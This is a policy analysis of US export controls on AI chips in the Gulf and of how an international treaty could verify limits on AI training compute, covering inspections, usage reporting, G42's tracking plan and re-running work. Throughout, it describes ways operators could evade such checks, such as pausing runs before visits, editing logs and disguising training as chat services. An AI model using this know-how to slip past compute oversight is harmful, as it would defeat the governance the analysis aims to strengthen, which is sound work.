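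Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that a government website listed the draft rule as withdrawn on 13 March. The Commerce Department had said the week before that it wanted to formalise the approach it took in its Saudi and Emirati deals. If it does so without publishing the terms, other governments will have no inspection standard to examine or copy.

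### What a visit can establish

An inspector can confirm how many chips a site has and what type they are if she has a fair sample and a test that only a genuine chip can pass. She can also follow the cables. Chips constantly exchange results during training, so a large run needs fast connections among thousands of them. If an operator claims that a hall only answers users' requests, fast links between all its racks are a reason to ask questions, but they don't prove cheating, because an owner may wire a cluster for both training and answering requests.

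Scher and Thiergart suggest cabling rules that would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only slow links leading out. The slow links could carry text answers but not the far larger updates that chips exchange during training. An inspector could check this arrangement without reading the operator's code, and they think it would need only minor changes to existing technology. The software in the March draft had a similar purpose, but an inspector cannot check software by looking at a rack, and an owner who controls the machines may be able to remove it.

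Access logs can show who entered the building and which accounts used the machines. An inspector can compare them with the declared list of customers and follow up on any undeclared account. But the operator keeps the logs and could have edited them. Even an unaltered log may contain only the name of a shell company, not who is behind it.

An inspector also sees the site only on the day of the visit. Operators regularly save the progress of a training run in case a machine fails. With a day's notice, they could stop a forbidden run, unplug cables and give the chips ordinary work during the inspection, then reconnect the cables and resume the run with little lost progress. A treaty would therefore need visits at short notice, or some way of watching the site between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared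 chips do not leave. They think states could begin such inspections immediately, because they require access to the building but no new chip technology. But inspectors could not learn from a visit or a camera in the hall what the chips computed last month, or whether someone has sent a copy of a model's weights abroad.

### Managed access

An inspector with full access would see much that is unrelated to the treaty, such as customers' names, model weights and the design of the security system. A host might refuse entry to protect this information, or use it as an excuse. Under managed access, a compromise from arms control, the host may cover its secrets but must still let inspectors see enough to check its claim.

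The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets one member request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. Under the convention's rules for managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means.

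The convention also lets hosts log off their computers, which would ruin an inspection of a data centre. These rules have little track record, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

In a data centre, managed access might begin with the operator covering screens and customer labels. The inspector would choose racks at random from a floor plan. The operator would move customers' work off those racks while a second inspector made sure no hardware left the hall. A test program that both sides had examined would check the chips, and the report would list only each chip's serial number and whether it passed.

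If the operator kept a room closed, the inspector could measure the electricity going into it. Each running H100 uses about a kilowatt, so a room drawing 50 kilowatts cannot be running more than about 50 of them, although it could hold many more that are switched off.

These checks protect secrets because each is limited to a narrow fact, such as whether a chip is genuine. It is much harder to tell whether a program is a forbidden training run without seeing the code or data that the operator most wants to hide. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, but they concede that building one would be difficult.

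BIS visits in the Gulf are unlikely to give anyone much practice in managed access. An Emirati company that wants more chips can't easily withhold things from BIS, and an American operator is dealing with its own government. A treaty's managed-access rules would have to work for a Chinese inspector in a Microsoft data centre and an American inspector in a Chinese one. Operators could test these rules in the Gulf with inspectors from a friendly third state, if Washington and the host agreed.

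## Reporting who uses the computing power

An inspector may find all the chips in their racks while a customer in another country uses them over a network. To identify that customer, a government needs usage reporting, meaning information about who uses a data centre's chips and for what. The table below shows four possible levels of detail in such reports, using the example of an imaginary company in Dubai that rents 2,000 chips for 60 days.

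| Level | What a report would contain | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | The company's name, its owners, and where its parent company has its headquarters | Company registers, payment records, interviews |
| Amount of compute | 2,000 chips for 60 days, or 2.88 million chip-hours | The operator's billing records |
| Pattern of use | Whether the chips worked together around the clock or were busy only at certain hours | Power meters and network counters |
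| Content of the workload | The program, the data it used and any model it produced | The customer's files, or the customer's own description |

Operators can measure how much computing a customer uses, and in what pattern, at the machines, but no machine can establish who the customer is. A chip could produce a signed record showing that it ran work for account 4071 on Tuesday, but finding out who controls that account takes company registers, bank records and sometimes an investigator. Better hardware therefore helps least with identity, which is what the US government most wants to know in the Gulf. More detailed reporting also reduces customers' privacy. A cloud company already has its customers' names and bills, but few customers would let a foreign government read their code and data.

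### What each arrangement covers

| Arrangement | Identity | Amount | Pattern | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement (2024) | G42 checks who its customers are | Not public | Not public | Chinese firms may not train AI systems; how anyone checks this is not public |
| Programme for approved data centres (2024, now removed) | Customer list twice a year | Computing power needed for each intended use | Not listed | A description of what each customer was doing |
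| Licences for G42 and Humain (2025) | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| G42's Common Operating Picture (2026) | Planned | Planned | Unclear | Unclear |
| US rule on remote access (November 2026) | Suppliers ask who owns or controls the customers | Whether use exceeds a threshold | Not listed | Declared in a few cases |

On paper, the 2024 programme for approved data centres required the most reporting, but the data centres themselves would have described their customers' work. None of the published terms requires a record of the pattern of use. Operators already collect one to keep their clusters running, and it could help distinguish a training run from ordinary service.

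### G42's plan to track its own chips

In February 2026 G42 announced a plan to develop an "assurance compute framework" for the American chips in its data centres. It presented the plan as a model for other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain.

The chips would operate inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules that the company says it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. G42 would restrict who can enter the rooms and log in to the machines, screen its staff, record activity continuously, and keep the regulated chips separate where necessary. It says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Following those principles is a looser commitment than passing an audit against the catalogue.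 NIST also wrote the catalogue to protect information systems, so a company could apply it carefully and still rent chips to the wrong customer.

The Common Operating Picture is the part that would inform Washington. G42 describes it as "continuous, verifiable visibility" into where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 could establish location by measuring signal delay or by a similar method. Control presumably means holding the keys to the building and the administrators' passwords. To check that use is authorised, G42 would have to compare the accounts running on the chips with a list of approved customers. The company does not say whether American officials would see the raw records, a live summary or only the alarms. It mentions "structured engagement channels" with regulators but does not specify them, and the term could cover a shared screen or a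 quarterly meeting.

Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state for economic affairs, described the plan more boldly. He told a House committee that it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters, as Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. He also called the plan a voluntary pilot, so G42 could presumably end it without breaking a licence, unless a secret licence term requires it.

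#### What "token-level" tracking could mean

G42 also plans to use cryptography to track how customers use its regulated clusters, with "token-level tracking and verification". It does not define the phrase, and "token" could have at least two meanings here.

In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. Cloud companies often charge customers by the number of tokens a model reads and writes, so tracking tokens could mean recording usage in great detail. This would work well for customers that send questions to a model that G42 runs. A customer that rents bare chips and installs its own software would produce no such count unless it honestly reported one through that software.

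In computer security, a token is a digital credential. G42 could issue a signed credential to each approved customer. The software that assigns jobs to chips would refuse any job without a valid signature and record which credential used which chips and for how long. Those records would measure compute use and tie each job to an account. Reading "token" this way fits better with G42's stated aim of confirming the "authorized application" of workloads. But a credential works for anyone who has it, so an approved customer could still run jobs for a company that G42 would have turned away.

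Cryptography could also reveal later changes to the records. Each entry in a log can include a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. An official who had saved the latest fingerprint every evening could detect if G42 had rewritten last month's log. The official could not detect a job that never entered the log, for example because an administrator had started it without using the normal software.

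The same technique can produce a fingerprint of a program. A matching fingerprint would show that the customer ran the program G42 had approved. An official could learn from the match what the program does only if somebody trustworthy had examined the program first.

G42's announcement includes no technical design, error rates or results from an outside tester, so it shows what the company is willing to offer Washington but not how well the tracking works. For a useful and fairly simple test, testers could rent chips through a front company, run a job with a borrowed credential, and ask an administrator to start another job outside the normal software. They would then check which of the three the system reported. They could also compare the log with the electricity meter. If the log shows 10,000 chips at work and the building is drawing enough power for 15,000, the log is incomplete. A treaty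 body would want testers from outside both G42 and the US government.

### How chips that stay in place can serve a restricted customer

The checks described so far would have missed the way many Chinese companies used American chips. A company in Shanghai could open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, upload its code and data, train a model on the chips there, and download the finished weights. The chips would stay in their racks, so their serial numbers would match the inventory and their location checks would succeed.

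The practice grew out of a gap in the rules. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not expressly say whether this covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of these chips, well above what their economies would suggest. The article accepts that some of the chips were probably smuggled onwards, but questions why anyone would smuggle chips when renting them seemed legal. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also describes Chinese companies renting capacity in Southeast Asia that they could not have bought.

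Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, became the best-known case. US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, says the US government has reportedly wanted to blacklist the company. Neither account reports that a court has confirmed the suspicions.

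A supplier investigating such a customer would naturally start by visiting its data centres and counting the chips. If chips were missing, the count could support an accusation of smuggling. If every chip was there, the supplier could say it had found no diversion, but it wouldn't have learned who was renting them. To find out, it would need the customer's contracts and access logs, and probably the ownership records of the companies named in them.

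The case also raises doubts about leaving these checks to suppliers. A company that investigates its own customers stands to lose sales if it finds something wrong. A treaty that relied on Nvidia's word about its customers would have the same weakness.

### The rule on remote access

BIS closed most of the gap with a new rule, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. According to Katten, they also include Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen, so the rule also affects some of the Gulf states' neighbours.

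The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). News reports and law firms gave slightly different dates because BIS had announced the rule a few days before publishing it. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. Data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

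#### The threshold of 12 million TPP

BIS sets the limit in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA gives a rounder figure of about 750, equivalent to about 300 of the newer chips sold to the Gulf, or four racks. Either G42 or Humain could therefore cross the threshold with less than 1% of the chips approved for it in November 2025.

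Splitting the work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold. BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one. Three linked sites that each give a Chinese company 300 H100s would together provide 900 and need a licence. It is less clear how to add up use by different customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site, their total is over the threshold, though none comes near it alone. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise how totals are calculated in their comments to BIS, which are due by 19 January 2027.

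The threshold also measures how many chips a customer can use at once, not the total computing done over time. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for two years without a licence. Renting 2,000 for a week would apparently require one, although the two-year rental provides about 36 times as much computing. This is less of a problem for BIS, which wants to keep large clusters out of Chinese hands, than it would be for a treaty body enforcing a limit on the total FLOP of a training run. The treaty body would need to know the length of each rental as well as its size.

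#### Changes of use after delivery

Earlier controls mostly applied when a chip was sold or moved. Under the new rule, a data centre also needs authorisation if it starts providing computing power above the threshold to a restricted company after the chips have arrived. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that a new requirement can therefore apply to chips already in a foreign building when their use changes. For shipments without a licence, the supplier must tell the recipient about this requirement.

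The rule applies in the Gulf too. G42 has been able to receive chips without a licence since July 2026, but that exemption does not appear to let it serve a large Chinese customer freely. The new control allows no licence exceptions unless BIS provides for them, according to National Law Review. Holland & Knight also reads the rule as adding a separate licence requirement for shipments to the UAE, except where only preapproved companies are involved, but BIS's summary does not list the UAE among the countries the rule adds.

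### How customer checks work

Suppose a data centre in Abu Dhabi wants 5,000 more chips. The supplier has to ask how the data centre checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. To answer, the data centre would collect each customer's registration papers, trace its ownership up to the ultimate parent, and find out where that parent has its headquarters. The supplier has to keep the answers and be able to show them to BIS.

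A supplier that gets no answer has to resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that it knew of facts that trigger the licence requirement. Without this presumption, a supplier could protect itself by asking as few questions as possible, since the requirement depends on what it knows. The presumption is much less effective against a data centre that lies, because a complete and plausible set of false papers could satisfy a supplier that has no other reason for suspicion.

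A data centre may not be able to identify the real user from a customer's ownership alone. The rule also covers customers outside the restricted countries who train models for a restricted company, help to train them, or supply it with models. For example, a Singaporean software firm with no Chinese shareholders might rent 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, train a model and deliver the weights to a client in Shanghai. Even with accurate ownership documents, the data centre would learn about the client only from the firm's contracts or from the firm itself.

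Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that suppliers and operators may have to find out about their customers' customers and how they use the capacity, and warns that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. Katten recommends that new contracts forbid resale to restricted companies and include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. It also suggests asking customers to state whether they will train models, and taking particular care with obscure resellers and with large clusters reserved for one customer. If data centres follow this advice, many more of them will have a contractual right to ask what their chips are being used for, though their evidence will still consist largely of customers' statements.

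### What reaches the US government

The companies keep most of the information from these checks. BIS can ask suppliers for it and will receive some when a company applies for a licence, but the checks do not produce a regular list of everyone who uses a data centre. A treaty body that took over BIS's files would therefore have much less information about ordinary customers than the companies do.

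The rule does introduce a monthly report, but for a different purpose. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Exports to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, provided that BIS receives a report on each month's transactions. Some summaries say the American recipients must report, but the law firms Katten and Morrison Foerster say the duty falls on the company that exports or transfers the chips. Other governments may resent the exemption for American companies.

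According to the National Law Review, each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These records would be useful for chip accounting, because BIS could use them to see how many chips an American cloud company had sent to Malaysia and when. They do not include who later rents the chips or what those customers run on them. The requirement also does not cover the Gulf states.

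BIS comes closest to monitoring the content of workloads through an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. Restricted companies may use chips above the threshold without a licence if they use them only for these systems. Systems that generate new text, images, video or software do not qualify. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier has made. Katten notes that another passage in the rule seems to require a licence for recommender systems after 90 days, and advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

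Someone has to judge whether such a system really only makes recommendations. The chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so a written declaration is weak evidence. Checking it would require access to the program, or at least to detailed records of the chips' activity. If BIS audited some declarations against such records, it would gain experience with the problem a treaty body would face whenever a state declared that a cluster was being used for something harmless.

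#### Why companies may hesitate to report

BIS maintains that some of the rentals were always illegal. It says the 2023 rule already applied if a restricted company bought the chips or was their exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight notes that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to disclose it themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and companies had some grounds for believing the rentals were legal. WilmerHale recalls that BIS had previously advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider was not shipping anything to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its legal authority in this area. If a court decided that BIS needed such a law, the controls on rentals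 and the accompanying customer checks could be invalidated.

The claim about the past discourages honest reporting. For example, a data centre that had rented 60% of its chips to a Chinese company since 2024 would have to apply for a licence by February 2027 to continue, and the application would reveal conduct BIS now considers a violation. Katten recommends that companies speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything. Some may quietly end the contract instead, and BIS would then lose the information. Governments with undisclosed clusters would be similarly tempted to keep them secret when making their first declarations under a treaty. The treaty's drafters could reduce this temptation by including a promise not to punish states for anything they declared by a certain date.

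Malaysia, like the United States, is asking for usage data. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and how much power they use, The Vanguard USA reports. Power use would not identify a customer, but Malaysia can collect the figures without an American licence. Host states also have a reason to collect more, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries which tolerate evasion of the new rule could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they buy.

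## Preventing diversion and verifying training are different tasks

Preventing diversion means checking that the chips are where they should be and serve permitted customers, while verifying training means checking what the chips computed, including for those customers. The US government wrote the Gulf conditions to prevent diversion, but a treaty that limited AI development would also require verifying training.

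Even a late inspection can reveal that a rack has been stolen, because the rack will still be missing, but a finished training run leaves the rack as it was. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but "computations do not leave physical traces". A training run does produce files, such as logs and the finished weights, but the owner can delete them or send them abroad.

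The two tasks also require suspicion of different parties. The Gulf deals treat American cloud companies as trusted operators. An American AI developer could rent a whole data-centre hall in Abu Dhabi from one of them and train a model of any size without breaking a rule against diversion. A treaty body would want to check that developer early on, because few others could afford a training run large enough to exceed a limit.

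Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate how well states could verify several kinds of agreement. They think states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, if the supplier will tolerate some risk of misuse. They think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. The Gulf deals resemble an agreement to share chips, while a limit on training is a rule on what data centres compute.

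### What a compliant cluster could train

Suppose G42 puts all 35,000 of its approved GB300s into one cluster and meets every condition on customers and reporting. How much it could train depends on the speed of the chip. Nvidia lists 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a rack of 72 chips working with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, which is 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. According to a footnote in *NVIDIA GB300*, a page by the vendor SuperX, that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Developers can rarely use this shortcut in training. Without it, a rack of the previous model reaches 180 × 10¹⁵, according to *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reports that the GB300 has the same 16-bit speed. A realistic maximum is therefore about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip.

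Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they reach 40% of their maximum, the cluster's speed is:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time the cluster performs:

3.5 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. The cluster would do that much computation in a week, or in as little as half that time if the developer trained with 8-bit numbers. Throughout the run, the inventory would be correct, the chips would pass their location checks, and there would be no Chinese customer for BIS to object to.

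The same calculation applies to a customer that BIS does want to restrict. The remote-access rule lets a Chinese company use up to 12 million TPP without a licence, which equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, the company could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

It would get somewhat less from GB300s. The export rules rate a chip by the number format in which it scores highest, and the GB300 is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers. By SemiAnalysis's figures, it scores 60,000 TPP, so 200 chips reach the threshold, not the 300 suggested by a comparison with H100s. In 16-bit training, those 200 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

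### The limits in treaty proposals

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limits are low because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous model, and because each year better methods let developers get more from the same computing power.

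Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in three other proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁷. The table shows how quickly the example cluster and a customer at the BIS threshold would reach each limit.

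| Limit | Proposal | 35,000 GB300s | Customer at 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 5 minutes | 9 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of an existing model | 48 minutes | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues: ban on new training | 8 hours | 39 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ban; Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: licence | 3 days | 13 months |
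| 10²⁷ FLOP | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: ban | 11 months | 106 years |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants its rule to make it harder for companies from restricted countries to train advanced models. Yet a Chinese company that stays just under the rule's threshold could break MIRI's proposed ban in less than six weeks. In about five months, it could match the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. BIS may accept this because the leading American developers train on far larger clusters. But even perfect enforcement of the American rule would not enforce the strictest treaty.

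The choice of limit also determines how often a verifier has to check. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain that nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around "breakout time", the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The equivalent here is the time a cluster would need to reach the compute limit. The example cluster would take 11 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors who came every few weeks would have several chances to notice the training run. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 8 hours, and only continuous monitoring would be fast enough to catch that.

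Some treaties might not limit FLOP at all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that, before widely releasing a powerful model, developers must test how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. A verifier would then need to confirm that the developer had tested the same model it released, which chip counts and customer lists can't show.

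### Declaring the work and accounting for the hours

Baker and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation RAND, divide verification into four checks. The verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as described, that the resulting models have the properties the treaty requires, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding a data centre. Diversion control helps mostly with the last check, because missing chips might go to hidden data centres.

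The operator would first declare which chips ran each job and when, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and its data. It could keep the files and give the verifier only the fingerprints, which the verifier could use to detect any later change to the files.

The verifier then has to make sure the declared jobs account for nearly all the time the chips were available. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. In 90 days, 35,000 chips provide 75.6 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 278,000 chip-hours, or 0.37% of the total, so to rule one out, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.6% of the hours. In any large cluster, some chips sit idle because they have failed or are waiting for work. If operators reported 5% of the hours as idle and nobody could check, those hours would be enough for 13 forbidden runs. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the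 verifier could leave up to 3.7% of the hours unexplained.

Accounting for hours is not quite enough, because an operator could exaggerate how long the permitted work took. It might declare that a chat service kept 10,000 chips busy all night when an efficient version of the program needed only 8,000, and use the other 2,000 for training. Baker and colleagues therefore list the important research problem of estimating how efficiently a given program could run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw.

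### Power and network signals

Some clues are visible from outside the chips. A chat service's power use tends to rise and fall over the day because people use it more when they are awake. A large training run usually keeps its chips busy day and night, with brief dips when they exchange results or save their progress. Training also produces much heavier traffic between the chips.

These patterns would probably show what a customer is running if the customer isn't hiding it. Scher and Thiergart doubt they would work against a government, which could run useless calculations at night to make a chat service look like training, or slow a training run to imitate daytime demand. They think classification might work if the verifier could briefly inspect the code and learn what signals each program produces. The cabling rules they suggest are more promising because they make a large run impractical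 and leave the verifier less to interpret.

Newer training methods make the signals harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from the better ones. Much of the computing therefore resembles running a model for users. Developers are also finding ways to train across distant sites with less traffic between them. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will soon be almost as efficient as training at a single site, and conclude that verification would have to include small data centres.

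A power meter is also too coarse on its own. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 0.37% of the example cluster's electricity over 90 days, so a whole-building meter with a 1% error could not reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose analogue sensors inside the data centre, paired with tamper-proof enclosures. Operators could add these to existing chips, but someone would first have to design suitable sensors and work out how to model each workload.

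### Re-running part of the work

To test whether a declaration is true, a verifier can repeat some of the work. Suppose the operator divides 90 days of declared work into 10,000 parts of about 13 minutes each and saves what it would take to repeat any of them. The verifier chooses parts at random, runs the declared program on the saved data, and compares the results with the originals. If 5% of the parts are false, the chance of choosing at least one false part in a sample of 60 is:

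1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Those 60 parts are only 0.6% of the original work, and a separate cluster of 1,000 GB300s would need about 19 days to repeat them. But 5% of the original cluster's work is more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator could hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by falsifying only 0.37% of the parts. To have the same chance of finding a falsified part, the verifier would need a sample of about 800, which the separate cluster would take more than eight months to repeat.

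Even if the operator is honest, the results may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and the last digits change if thousands of chips add them in a slightly different order. The verifier has to allow for these small differences without letting an operator use them to cheat. A dishonest operator could also write code and data that pass a partial re-run while doing something else in the rest of the run. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the open research problems.

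Somebody also has to own the cluster that does the checking. It would handle secret code and data, so the operator must be sure that nothing leaks. The verifier must also be sure that the operator hasn't tampered with the machines. Harack and colleagues nevertheless think that states could, within a few years, build a scheme that includes a data centre both sides trust.

### Security features and separate devices

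Chips could record what they run. Secure boot stops a chip from loading low-level software that someone has altered. Confidential Computing keeps a program and its data encrypted while the chip works on them, and the chip can sign an attestation of the program it has loaded. Some versions of these features are already common because they protect customers from hackers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses attestation to confirm a chip's identity and configuration, and a treaty body would need attestation to confirm the workload.

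Baker and colleagues think security features in chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but they also describe severe difficulties. A foreign government would have to trust the manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure. Scher and Thiergart say the basic technology for confirming which model is running should be available soon, but they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

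A separate device avoids some of this dependence because both sides can examine its design before installation. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared job. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips that chip can exchange data with. If anyone tried to open the processor's enclosure, the enclosure could destroy the chip.

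Ammann, who helped design FlexHEGs, and Hastings-Woodhouse want the processor to block forbidden computations as well as report them. Several governments would have to approve any change to its rules. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues were more cautious, writing that many of these technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested, and that the strongest network devices would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

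The paper concludes that, until much more research is done, a determined state could probably get around both the chip features and the separate devices. It had not been formally peer reviewed, but it draws on 18 expert interviews and the existing literature. It covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so methods designed for that scale could miss a run just above MIRI's limit.

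### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large training run needs people to prepare data, write code and repair machines. A treaty could give them a confidential way to report violations and protect them from punishment. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately about what a cluster did in a given week and compare their answers with the logs. National intelligence agencies would look for the same information without permission.

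Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use and interviews nearly as simple, since neither needs new technology. They are unsure how well either would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. The lower limits support Baker and colleagues' doubts, because if an existing cluster can complete a forbidden run during one night shift, the organisers may need only a small, carefully chosen team.

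Governments could use cruder methods while they wait for better technology. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this last resort reliable, and technically it is, but a state that has spent billions on a data centre will not readily agree to it.

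### G42's claim about its telemetry

G42 says it can already look for very large training runs. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the company's data centres collect telemetry, or measurements from inside the buildings, which lets staff follow unusual changes as they happen. These include changes in computing levels that might mean a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. G42 was trying to obtain more American chips at the time, and the article describes no independent test of the monitoring.

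A basic version of this is plausible. If the imaginary company in Dubai rented 2,000 GB300s for 60 days and ran them at 40% of their maximum speed, it could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP. G42 could flag this customer from its billing records without seeing any code.

It would be much harder to establish that the customer had trained a model. A chat service with many users might need as many chips as a training run, and a customer hiding a training run could split it across several accounts or disguise its pattern. The alarm would also go to G42 first. That may be adequate for detecting suspicious customers, but it provides weak evidence about G42 itself, which also trains models.

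An outside team could test the claim by renting chips and running a mix of chat services, openly declared training, and training disguised as a chat service. G42's staff would try to tell them apart, and the team would publish how many disguised runs the staff missed and how many honest customers they wrongly accused. The results would be useful to a treaty body even if the system performed poorly.

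### Which parts of the deals serve both tasks

| Provision | Against diversion | For verifying training | Still missing for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory (reporting duty public, details secret) | Shows whether chips have gone | Gives the most a site could compute | A record of what each chip did |
| Location checks | Show that chips are still in an approved area | Show which chips a verifier must monitor | Precision to the building |
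| Site visits (forecast for the licences) | Confirm the count | Let inspectors look at the cabling | Monitoring between visits |
| Customer checks | Keep out restricted companies | Show whom to ask about a run | Checks on approved customers' work |
| Threshold of 12 million TPP | Limits restricted companies' computing power | Caps the speed of their training, not its total size | A limit on total FLOP for everyone |
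| Declarations for recommender systems | Exempt some restricted companies' harmless use | Describe what a program does | A way to test the description |
| American operators | Control access to the chips | Could install sensors and record jobs | Checks on the operators' own training |
| G42's telemetry (company's claim) | Might reveal unusual customers | Might reveal very large runs | Independent tests |
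| G42's exclusion of Chinese staff | Removes one possible route to China | No benefit, and a problem if inspectors are Chinese | A way to admit inspectors from all members |

The two tasks conflict most clearly over the exclusion of Chinese nationals, which Semafor also reports. Excluding them makes sense if the purpose is to keep China away from the chips, but under a treaty that included China, Chinese inspectors would expect to enter the same building.

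The public terms do not require operators to save their work so that someone else can re-run it, or to install sensors that the operators cannot alter. They also do not provide a data centre for re-running work or a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Secret licence terms may include some of these measures, but the stated purpose of the Gulf deals would not require them.

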